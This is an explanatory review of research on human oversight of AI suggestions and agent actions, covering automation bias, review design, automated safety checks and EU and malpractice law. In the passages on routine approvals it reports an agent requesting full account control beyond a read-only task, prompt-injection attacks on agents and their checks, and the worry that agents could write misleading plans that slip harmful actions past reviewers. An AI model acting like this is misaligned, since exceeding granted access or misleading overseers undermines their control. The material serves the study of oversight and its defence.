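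Interrupting works best when the user can undo the mistake. A user who notices after two minutes that an agent has rewritten the wrong function can restore the old version, but two minutes may be far too late if the agent has deleted a live database. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, based on a separate sample of actions by its customers' software. Watching is therefore a sensible approach to most of the work, but agents take so many actions that even this small share includes many that nobody can undo.

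The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch from start to finish, but the longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran for more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch an agent for that long, and Bainbridge's warning about displays on which almost nothing happens applies to those who try.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Some developers may approve commands quickly because they plan to check the finished code, which would make sense if code review caught the same problems. Wu and colleagues found that 52% of developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

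The types of action included reading secret files and running destructive commands, whose effects may never appear in the code. Only 20% of all the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had no later opportunity to discover these actions.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and see more prompts.

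Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line view of what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without checking closely, though they may simply be more careful people. All of these figures are self-reported, so developers could be wrong about how closely they look.

### When finished code is rarely reversed

An agent's finished work usually goes into a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it joins the main code. If the change causes trouble, a developer can reverse it with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts happen after people have had a chance to use the code, so the share of changes reverted looks like a better test of quality than the share approved.

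*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

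The researchers found that developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. It is less certain how much of the doubling in output came from AI. Comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, while allowing for changes that affected everyone, gives an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling occurred at the same time for users and non-users.

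Review changed much more than the revert share did:

- The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.
- The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

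The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Some changes need no comment, so these approvals weren't necessarily careless. But if reviewers had reviewed as carefully as before, they would probably have written more comments as the amount of code grew, unless the code had become much cleaner or AI tools were already raising the same points.

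The stable revert share might mean that quality held up, perhaps because the AI reviewers caught problems that the humans no longer looked for. He and colleagues also found no jump in bug fixes during the two weeks after an AI-written change. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, which seems right, but a slower decline would be much harder to detect.

A fault appears in the revert count only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and reverts that change instead of repairing it. If 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, the revert share is 2%. If 8% are faulty but developers notice and revert only a quarter, the share is still 2%, while the faulty code left in place has tripled from 2% of changes to 6%. Lighter review could plausibly both let more faults through and make developers less likely to notice and revert them.

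There can also be more reverts to deal with even when they make up a steady or smaller share of the work. The researchers estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts.

Some problems never lead to a revert, such as code that works but is so complicated that the next change takes twice as long, or a change that its author can't explain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that agents made people more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of their own code.

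The company in this research was unusually keen on AI and set no limits on what its developers could spend on it, so its experience may not be typical. But human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46% for other changes. Some of that fall may come from undetected AI use, or from longer changes that need fewer comments per line.

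At the company that doubled its output, about a third of pull requests now have no human reviewer. If one of those changes fails a year later, only the developer whose agent wrote it is likely to know how it works, and that developer may never have read it closely.

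## Design measures meant to make people check

Warnings and training only partly protect reviewers from complacency, so designers have tried to build software that makes reviewers check suggestions. A fair test of these designs must count both the errors reviewers catch and the correct suggestions they reject.

### Deciding first

The best-known measure makes people record their own judgment before the AI's suggestion appears. A doctor who has already written "see today" should notice if the AI's draft tells the patient to wait. Researchers call this and similar designs cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt habitual thinking.

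Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation at once. The three forcing designs showed the suggestion only after people made their own decision, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button.

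The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate derived from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. Another 26% rejected its suggestion but picked a different wrong ingredient, so people using these designs still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

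Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people in the forcing designs also made less use of the correct suggestions. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the forcing designs would have scored about 65% and the ordinary ones 69%. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion did about five times as much harm as missing a right one. This estimate is rough because the 5-point gap in the last row could be due to chance.

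The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment is therefore better evidence for making people pause in general than for having them decide before they see the AI's suggestion.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but did not rate them as significantly less trustworthy or appealing. However, people who liked and trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, so a company that picks its design by user satisfaction may pick the wrong one.

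The benefit also seemed larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, their rate of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for other people. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler question of what to remove. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found no significant effect of this trait on how much dermatologists relied on an AI, although that AI gave only a classification, with no explanation to think about.

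### Two trials with doctors

Two trials published in 2026 tested deciding first in medicine, and neither found that it improved accuracy.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians who answered first scored 75% using conventional resources, then 82% after they saw the AI's analysis and revised their answers. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point gap was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was large enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.

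On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688. That 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

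The AI averaged 87% by itself, so a physician who copied it would have done well. The trial therefore shows little about whether deciding first helps people resist bad advice.

In the study, the physician's answer seems to have influenced the AI's second opinion, despite instructions to disregard it. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first.

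WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release, describes research finding that AI advice can make a decision worse if the person doesn't realise it repeats what she already knows. A doctor could easily mistake that repetition for independent support. A simple fix would be for the software to generate the AI's answer before it receives the doctor's, and keep it hidden until she has committed to her own.

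The other trial did test resistance to bad advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first.

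Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so each group's accuracy there was also its catch rate. People who saw the AI's answer first caught 65% of its errors, while people who decided first caught 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The accuracy of initial answers did not fall significantly among the people who decided first, so they had not become worse at listening. But they lost confidence in those answers, and did so sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Repeated disagreement with a system they believed to be 96% accurate may have made them doubt themselves. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported noticing it when the researchers asked directly.

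This trial was small. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, and the recordings in the last block came with mismatched pictures of the sound, which may have confused people. The inflated accuracy figure also made the AI seem unusually authoritative. But hospitals may also tell staff how a system performed in validation, and that figure can be out of date when the system starts to fail.

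*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found more favourable results in kidney medicine. Clinicians rarely changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. Most could apparently keep to a correct answer, at least when the model was strong and had not been deliberately made to give wrong advice.

Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion probably helps when the person has good grounds for her first answer and reason to stand by it. In Anthropic's trial of data analysts, 60% switched sides when the agent disagreed with them, but they had much less reason to resist because both options were defensible.

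Doctors shouldn't have to write a full reply before seeing the AI's draft, because they would then no longer need the draft. A doctor could instead first record only how urgent the message is, such as whether the patient should come in today, this week or not at all. Chen and colleagues found that most of the dangerous drafts got the urgency wrong, so this is the most important judgment for her to make independently. The software could then interrupt her only if the draft implied a different urgency. If each judgment took three seconds, this would take five minutes per 100 messages. The measure would need testing to see whether doctors keep to their first judgment.

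### Explanations that persuade

Explanations meant to help reviewers spot an AI's bad reasoning can instead make them more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it is correct. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three sets of tasks and an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. People did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further.

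Highlighting the parts of an image behind an AI's answer has not solved the problem of people accepting its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When it also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind its answer, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The highlights sometimes marked irrelevant parts of the image, which should have warned clinicians that the AI might be wrong.

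A written rationale can be even more persuasive because it gives the reviewer an argument to repeat. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions to advance or reject 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others also saw its reasons. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those who worked alone, especially when it recommended rejection.

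Both groups with AI made better decisions than the people working alone, but the reasons brought no further improvement. The benchmark was the judgment of four human experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) covers a newer version of the research, in which explanations discouraged evaluators from overriding bad recommendations. This would be especially harmful in a first round of screening, since a rejected proposal may not get a second look.

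Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, which could reconcile such results with the hope that explanations can help. In their experiments, people used an AI to find the way out of a maze. When the maze was hard, an explanation that drew the proposed route reduced over-reliance, because following a line until it hits a wall is much easier than solving the maze.

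A paragraph of medical reasoning gives the reader a second thing that is hard to check. To find a false step, she has to know the subject well enough to have made the diagnosis herself. Designers can judge an explanation by whether it makes a wrong answer quicker to spot.

People may choose not to look at an explanation even when one is available. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that people deciding on loans undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal discrimination against borrowers.

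### Marking doubtful passages and linking to sources

A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation and contains no argument. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes after a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the AI's estimated chance of being right. The researchers warned of a "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of their paper but dropped that language in an August 2026 revision. They reported that error-catching did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support they tested (p = 0.055).

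Buçinca and colleagues also tested showing a confidence score beside the explanation whenever the AI was unsure. This made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone.

A co-pilot could be more specific and highlight the sentences in a draft that it is least sure about. This tells the doctor where to look, but it can also make her relax about everything else. Suppose she normally catches 40% of errors. With highlighting, she catches 80% of the errors in highlighted passages and only 10% of those elsewhere. If the highlights cover 60% of the errors, her catch rate is

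0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%.

If the highlights cover only 30% of the errors, the share of errors doctors catch falls to 31%, which is worse than with no highlighting. The highlights must cover at least 43% of the errors to be worth having. A hospital could measure this coverage on old drafts with known mistakes before showing doctors any highlights.

Links to sources have a mixed record. Readers can take the mere presence of a source as a sign of accuracy, as in the experiment where citations made physicians more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. A link to a 20-page guideline also does little to reduce the work of checking.

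A link to the exact evidence is more promising. In the earlier example, a five-minute check was not worth doing when 1% of drafts were wrong, because it saved only 0.8 minutes on average. If the software puts the patient's latest potassium result beside the sentence about potassium, the check might take ten seconds. Even if it caught only a quarter as many errors, it would be worth doing, because it would save an average of 0.2 minutes and take 0.17. But reviewers can't use these links to find what a draft leaves out, because a missing sentence has no link.

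### Friction only where the stakes are high

Even a short delay adds up when it applies to every draft. A 30-second wait on each of 100 drafts takes 50 minutes, while the same wait on only the five riskiest takes two and a half minutes. People also get used to interruptions that are usually pointless, as they do with drug alerts.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, bases the approval an AI agent needs on the risk of its action. An agent can read data without approval, needs one person's approval for low-risk changes, and needs stricter approval to move money, delete data or write to outsiders. Reviewers should see the proposed action, its likely consequences and the evidence. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action.

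Sorting actions by risk is the difficult part. AWS recommends fixed rules and warns against using a language model that has processed the same untrusted material as the agent, because a hostile web page could lead the model to classify a dangerous action as routine. A reviewer can give standing approval to a narrowly defined command, but not to a whole class of actions, because that would end review of the class.

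Fixed rules would be less reliable for patient messages, because a draft that wrongly tells a patient to wait may look harmless. The software should judge risk from the patient's message and chart as well as from the draft. A message that mentions chest pain needs careful review even if the draft is reassuring.

The guidance is sensible, but it reports no trial. Reviewers can also get into the habit of clicking through confirmation boxes on high-stakes actions if they see enough of them, so the employer still has to measure the catch rate for those actions separately.

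Another way to be selective is to show advice only to people who need it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance did not improve average accuracy, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. It helped most when the clinician was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, and did harm when the AI's confidence was low. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study, proposes that the AI read the cases in which its confidence is high and that clinicians read the rest, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure.

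That would spare a confident, correct doctor from a bad suggestion, but it would also withhold help from a confident doctor who is wrong.

Letting users choose whether to see AI advice may not help much either. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer. Some had access to AI advice that was deliberately wrong. These people almost stopped declining and were right about a third as often as people without the advice, yet their confidence nearly doubled. They declined less often whether they had asked for the advice or the software had displayed it automatically.

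Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them seek and follow the advice less. They also declined to answer more often, though they still declined much less often than people with no AI. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments can't show how many good suggestions such incentives would lead people to reject.

### Practice with planted errors

Employers can also use planted errors to teach. The software puts a wrong dose into a draft. If the doctor presses send, the software stops the message and shows her the line in the chart she should have checked.

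This gives her information she can't get from ordinary work. If the busy doctor who saw errors in only 2% of drafts learns that she misses four in five planted errors, she can divide the 2% by her 20% catch rate to get the true figure of 10%, which gives her a reason to check more.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error could be given a break, a different task or more training. They also recommend regular work without AI, so that people keep the skills they need to judge its output. These ideas are reasonable and have a long history in other industries, but the paper is an argument and reports no new experiment.

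The main danger of practising on planted errors is that people learn to find only those types of error. Someone who has seen twenty wrong doses may become very good at spotting wrong doses but no better at noticing missing advice. A fair test would train people on some types of error, measure their catch rate on other types, and count how many correct suggestions they reject after the training.

Staff may also resent the practice. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use monitoring data to judge performance, and that people will aim for whatever the measure rewards. A doctor who fears a disciplinary meeting has good reason to reject any suggestion that looks odd. Keeping practice results from her manager would reduce that fear but make it harder to act on repeated failures.

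### Showing competing options

When a co-pilot offers two drafts with different advice, the reader has to decide which is right, and that takes at least some thought. A reader shown a single draft may ask only whether it is acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents could likewise offer alternatives before a consequential step.

Everett and colleagues' system similarly set the physician's diagnoses beside the AI's in a table, with the evidence for and against each. Both groups of physicians could see this table, so the trial can't isolate its effect. In about 10% of the cases where the physician had answered first, the AI failed to produce the table.

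Giving people several options helps only if the options differ on the point the AI got wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs, the AI offered four replacements for an ingredient. When it had misidentified the main source of carbohydrate, all four options replaced the wrong ingredient.

A designer could reduce this problem by having the AI make the best case for a different diagnosis, or by using a second model that isn't given the first one's answer. The trivia players with two AI teammates got better at choosing between conflicting answers, but they had time to discuss them. A doctor with forty messages would have to read eighty drafts. Competing options therefore make more sense for a treatment plan than for a paperwork request.

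### The dispute over routine approvals

All these measures assume that a person should do the checking. Some companies now dispute this for an agent's routine actions. They would leave those actions to automated checks and have people review only plans and consequential choices.

*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports an argument by Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start doing a poor job "pretty quickly". Amazon's alternative combines automated limits, narrow permissions and complete records. Each agent has its own identity, and the person who set it to work remains responsible for what it does. Hembree points out that Amazon also sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each step.

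The strongest evidence on this side is the test in which an automated check caught 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the check. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

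In a second outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded while the automated check was on. But with the check off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models, so the models' own resistance explains almost all of the result.

In one example from Anthropic's own offices, an engineer asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. A check compared the action with the request and blocked the action. A tired engineer asked to approve it could easily have done so, because the task required setting up a role.

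Automation can also improve the reviewing that is left to people. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous. A check that flags 89% of those and 0.4% of the safe ones would send about 13 actions to a person, and 9 of them would be dangerous. A reviewer who finds that most prompts deserve rejection has good reason to read them. But the check would miss the tenth dangerous action, and no person would see it before it ran.

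The biggest gap in the case for automation is the question of how well people will review high-stakes changes to live systems after months of seeing very little. Anthropic still advises people to review those changes themselves. The evidence that people do better with plans and important choices is also thin. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but nobody has reported how many bad plans they approve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers often influence an agent's work by revising its plan before it starts and steering it away from likely problems. In the trial of data analysts, though, people made the kind of judgment that supporters of automation want to reserve for them, and they followed the agent 86% of the time.

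Mitchell and colleagues start from the reviewer's needs and skills. They argue that today's systems give people a stream of approval requests that wears down the attention and knowledge needed to judge them. They would redesign both the software and the job, with pauses at important moments, related actions grouped for review, shared shifts for long tasks, and no productivity targets that reward quick approval. The reviewer also should not benefit from the action going ahead.

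The paper's best evidence is the long record of automation research, which found that people lose skill and awareness when a machine does the work and they only watch. The paper also extends its concern about training on accepted suggestions to agents. If agents learn from tired reviewers' approvals, they may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper notes that developers already treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, so a misleading plan could get a series of harmful actions past them.

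The paper doesn't show how much any of its remedies would help. It recommends that reviewers decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, which didn't help the people listening to heart sounds, and it doesn't estimate what breaks, shifts and practice would cost. It also doesn't show that a well-rested, well-trained reviewer could match an automated check on a thousand commands a day.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and almost nobody on either side defends a prompt before every command. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for things that need no human judgment, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. AWS tells customers that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", but also that an agent has no limits if a person reviews none of its actions.

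They disagree about what a person needs to stay useful once the routine prompts are gone. If skill depends on regular practice, a reviewer who sees only the rare hard case will slowly get worse, and companies will have to pay for practice that produces nothing else. If it depends mainly on knowing the project and having time to think, fewer prompts should make her better. A company could find out by randomly assigning teams to automated checks alone or automated checks with regular practice, then planting a few bad plans and dangerous actions after six months. The wait is necessary because a test in the first week would measure the skills people brought with them.

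## Who answers for an accepted suggestion

Courts and regulators sometimes decide for companies which AI suggestions a person must check. They can require a reviewer, examine whether the review was genuine, and hold the reviewer liable for a mistake. This puts conflicting pressures on reviewers, since a radiologist can lose a lawsuit after rejecting an AI's finding and a lawyer can be fined for accepting an AI's citation.

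### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain safety-regulated products and AI used in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to qualify. The category would normally include a tool that ranks job applicants but not one that completes code.

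Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to this job must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act defines as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much
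- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The Act's definition of automation bias covers both the doctor who never opened the abnormal blood test and the one who opened it but still trusted the draft.

The fourth item gives the reviewer a power but doesn't require her to use it well. A team could have a working reject button yet catch only 20% of errors. A regulator might still argue that such a team isn't overseeing the system "effectively", although Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or minimum time per decision.

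One much stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the Act for putting the duty about automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to assign people with the necessary skills but has no matching duty about automation bias. Yet many of the bias's causes are in the workplace. For example, a software company that puts a warning on the screen can't stop a hospital from doubling the number of messages each doctor has to answer.

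Awareness is also hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too heavily on the system, a regulator would often need to know the right decision, and many decisions have no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. That would help, since some kinds of awareness seem to work better than others. Warning writers about biased autocomplete did not stop it from shifting their opinions, but telling people that an AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced their errors.

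Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules until it decided they were ready to apply, or until fixed deadlines, whichever came first, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made those deadlines the starting dates, so Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

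Systems already in use by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14 but weakened a separate duty to train staff. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

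### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A suggested line of code would not normally count as such a decision.

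An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the computer proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data behind her score and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its business customers made the actual decisions.

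If that argument had succeeded, she might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took this description from the German court that referred the case. The phrase sets no numerical threshold, so a company can't assume it is safe because its staff override 5% of scores.

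A decision that falls under Article 22 can still be lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, which Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, describe what counts as meaningful human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

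This is a different test from whether the reviewer's trust is justified. Suppose two loan officers each follow the score 99% of the time. One reads every application and nearly always agrees with the score. The other has good evidence that the score is accurate and follows it without reading the applications. The second officer may be right to trust the score, but she probably isn't providing the involvement the guidelines describe, because she never looks at the applicant's own circumstances. To tell the two apart, a regulator needs to know what each officer looked at.

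A lender could test its officers by hiding the score on a random sample of applications until they have reached a provisional decision. If they would have approved 30 of 100 low-scoring applicants but approve only one after seeing the scores, they are mostly deferring to the scores. The test wouldn't show whether the officers or the scores better predict who will repay.

### Doctors who disagree with the AI

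Data protection law gives an organisation a reason to want reviewers who sometimes disagree with the AI, but malpractice law can give those reviewers a reason to go along with it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on experiments with mock jurors that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

The researchers gave more than 1,300 members of the public hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The descriptions varied at random in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes. The table combines figures for the brain bleed from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

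| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's correct finding made it look worse. That is partly reasonable, because a warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. But jurors who know only about this one warning can't tell how many false ones she had correctly dismissed.

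Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist believes are clear, and two of them show a bleed. If she overrides every flag, she misses both. If both patients then sue and juries behave as they did in the experiment, she can expect to lose about 1.5 cases, compared with 1.1 if she had never used the AI. If she accepts every flag and orders another scan each time, she catches both bleeds, but 98 people have a scan they didn't need.

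Those patients and their insurers bear most of the cost of the extra scans, while the radiologist bears much of the cost of a lawsuit, so she has a legal reason to accept flags she believes are wrong. Bernstein calls the likely result "defensive medicine". It would appear in a hospital's records as a high acceptance rate, although it reflects neither trust in the AI nor a failure to check.

The pressure is weaker when the AI's suggestion is reassuring. A doctor who sees a patient after the draft advised waiting has little to fear from a jury, but ignoring a draft that advised the patient to come in that day carries a much greater risk.

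A similar pattern appears when the advice is about treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated and extended a US experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had described in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Participants read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy, after which the patient came to harm. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings from 1,202 American adults, rearranged by the dose the doctor gave:

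| Dose the patient received | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the doctor chose, her rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it. She was rated lowest when she rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care. Among 248 German physicians, that choice was also rated lowest, at 5.31, compared with 6.03 for accepting the same advice. German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint themselves, so the pressure to accept AI advice does not come only from American juries.

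These ratings come from a single invented case, and the differences are modest. Every version of the case ended in harm, but a doctor deciding what to do has to consider how likely harm is, and overriding bad advice lowers that risk.

Hospitals can reduce the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. In another experiment by Bernstein's group, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors said she had failed in her duty of care. When she had read it once before seeing the result and once after, 52.9% said so. The second workflow adds both an extra reading and an independent first judgment, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

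In the second workflow, the reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer. In the trial with recorded heart sounds, people who decided first caught fewer of the AI's errors than those who saw its answer first. A procedure can therefore make a reviewer look more careful in court without making her more accurate. The second workflow also takes time, and Bettelheim notes that radiologists may not have enough.

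In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association also wants hospitals, insurers and technology companies to be responsible when they require the use of a product that makes a harmful error.

The second demand makes sense, since a doctor who can't refuse a tool has little control over the risk. Whether the first does depends on what "as intended" means. If it includes reading each draft properly, doctors would keep a legal reason to check. If pressing send is enough, they would bear less of the loss from errors and so have less reason to look for them.

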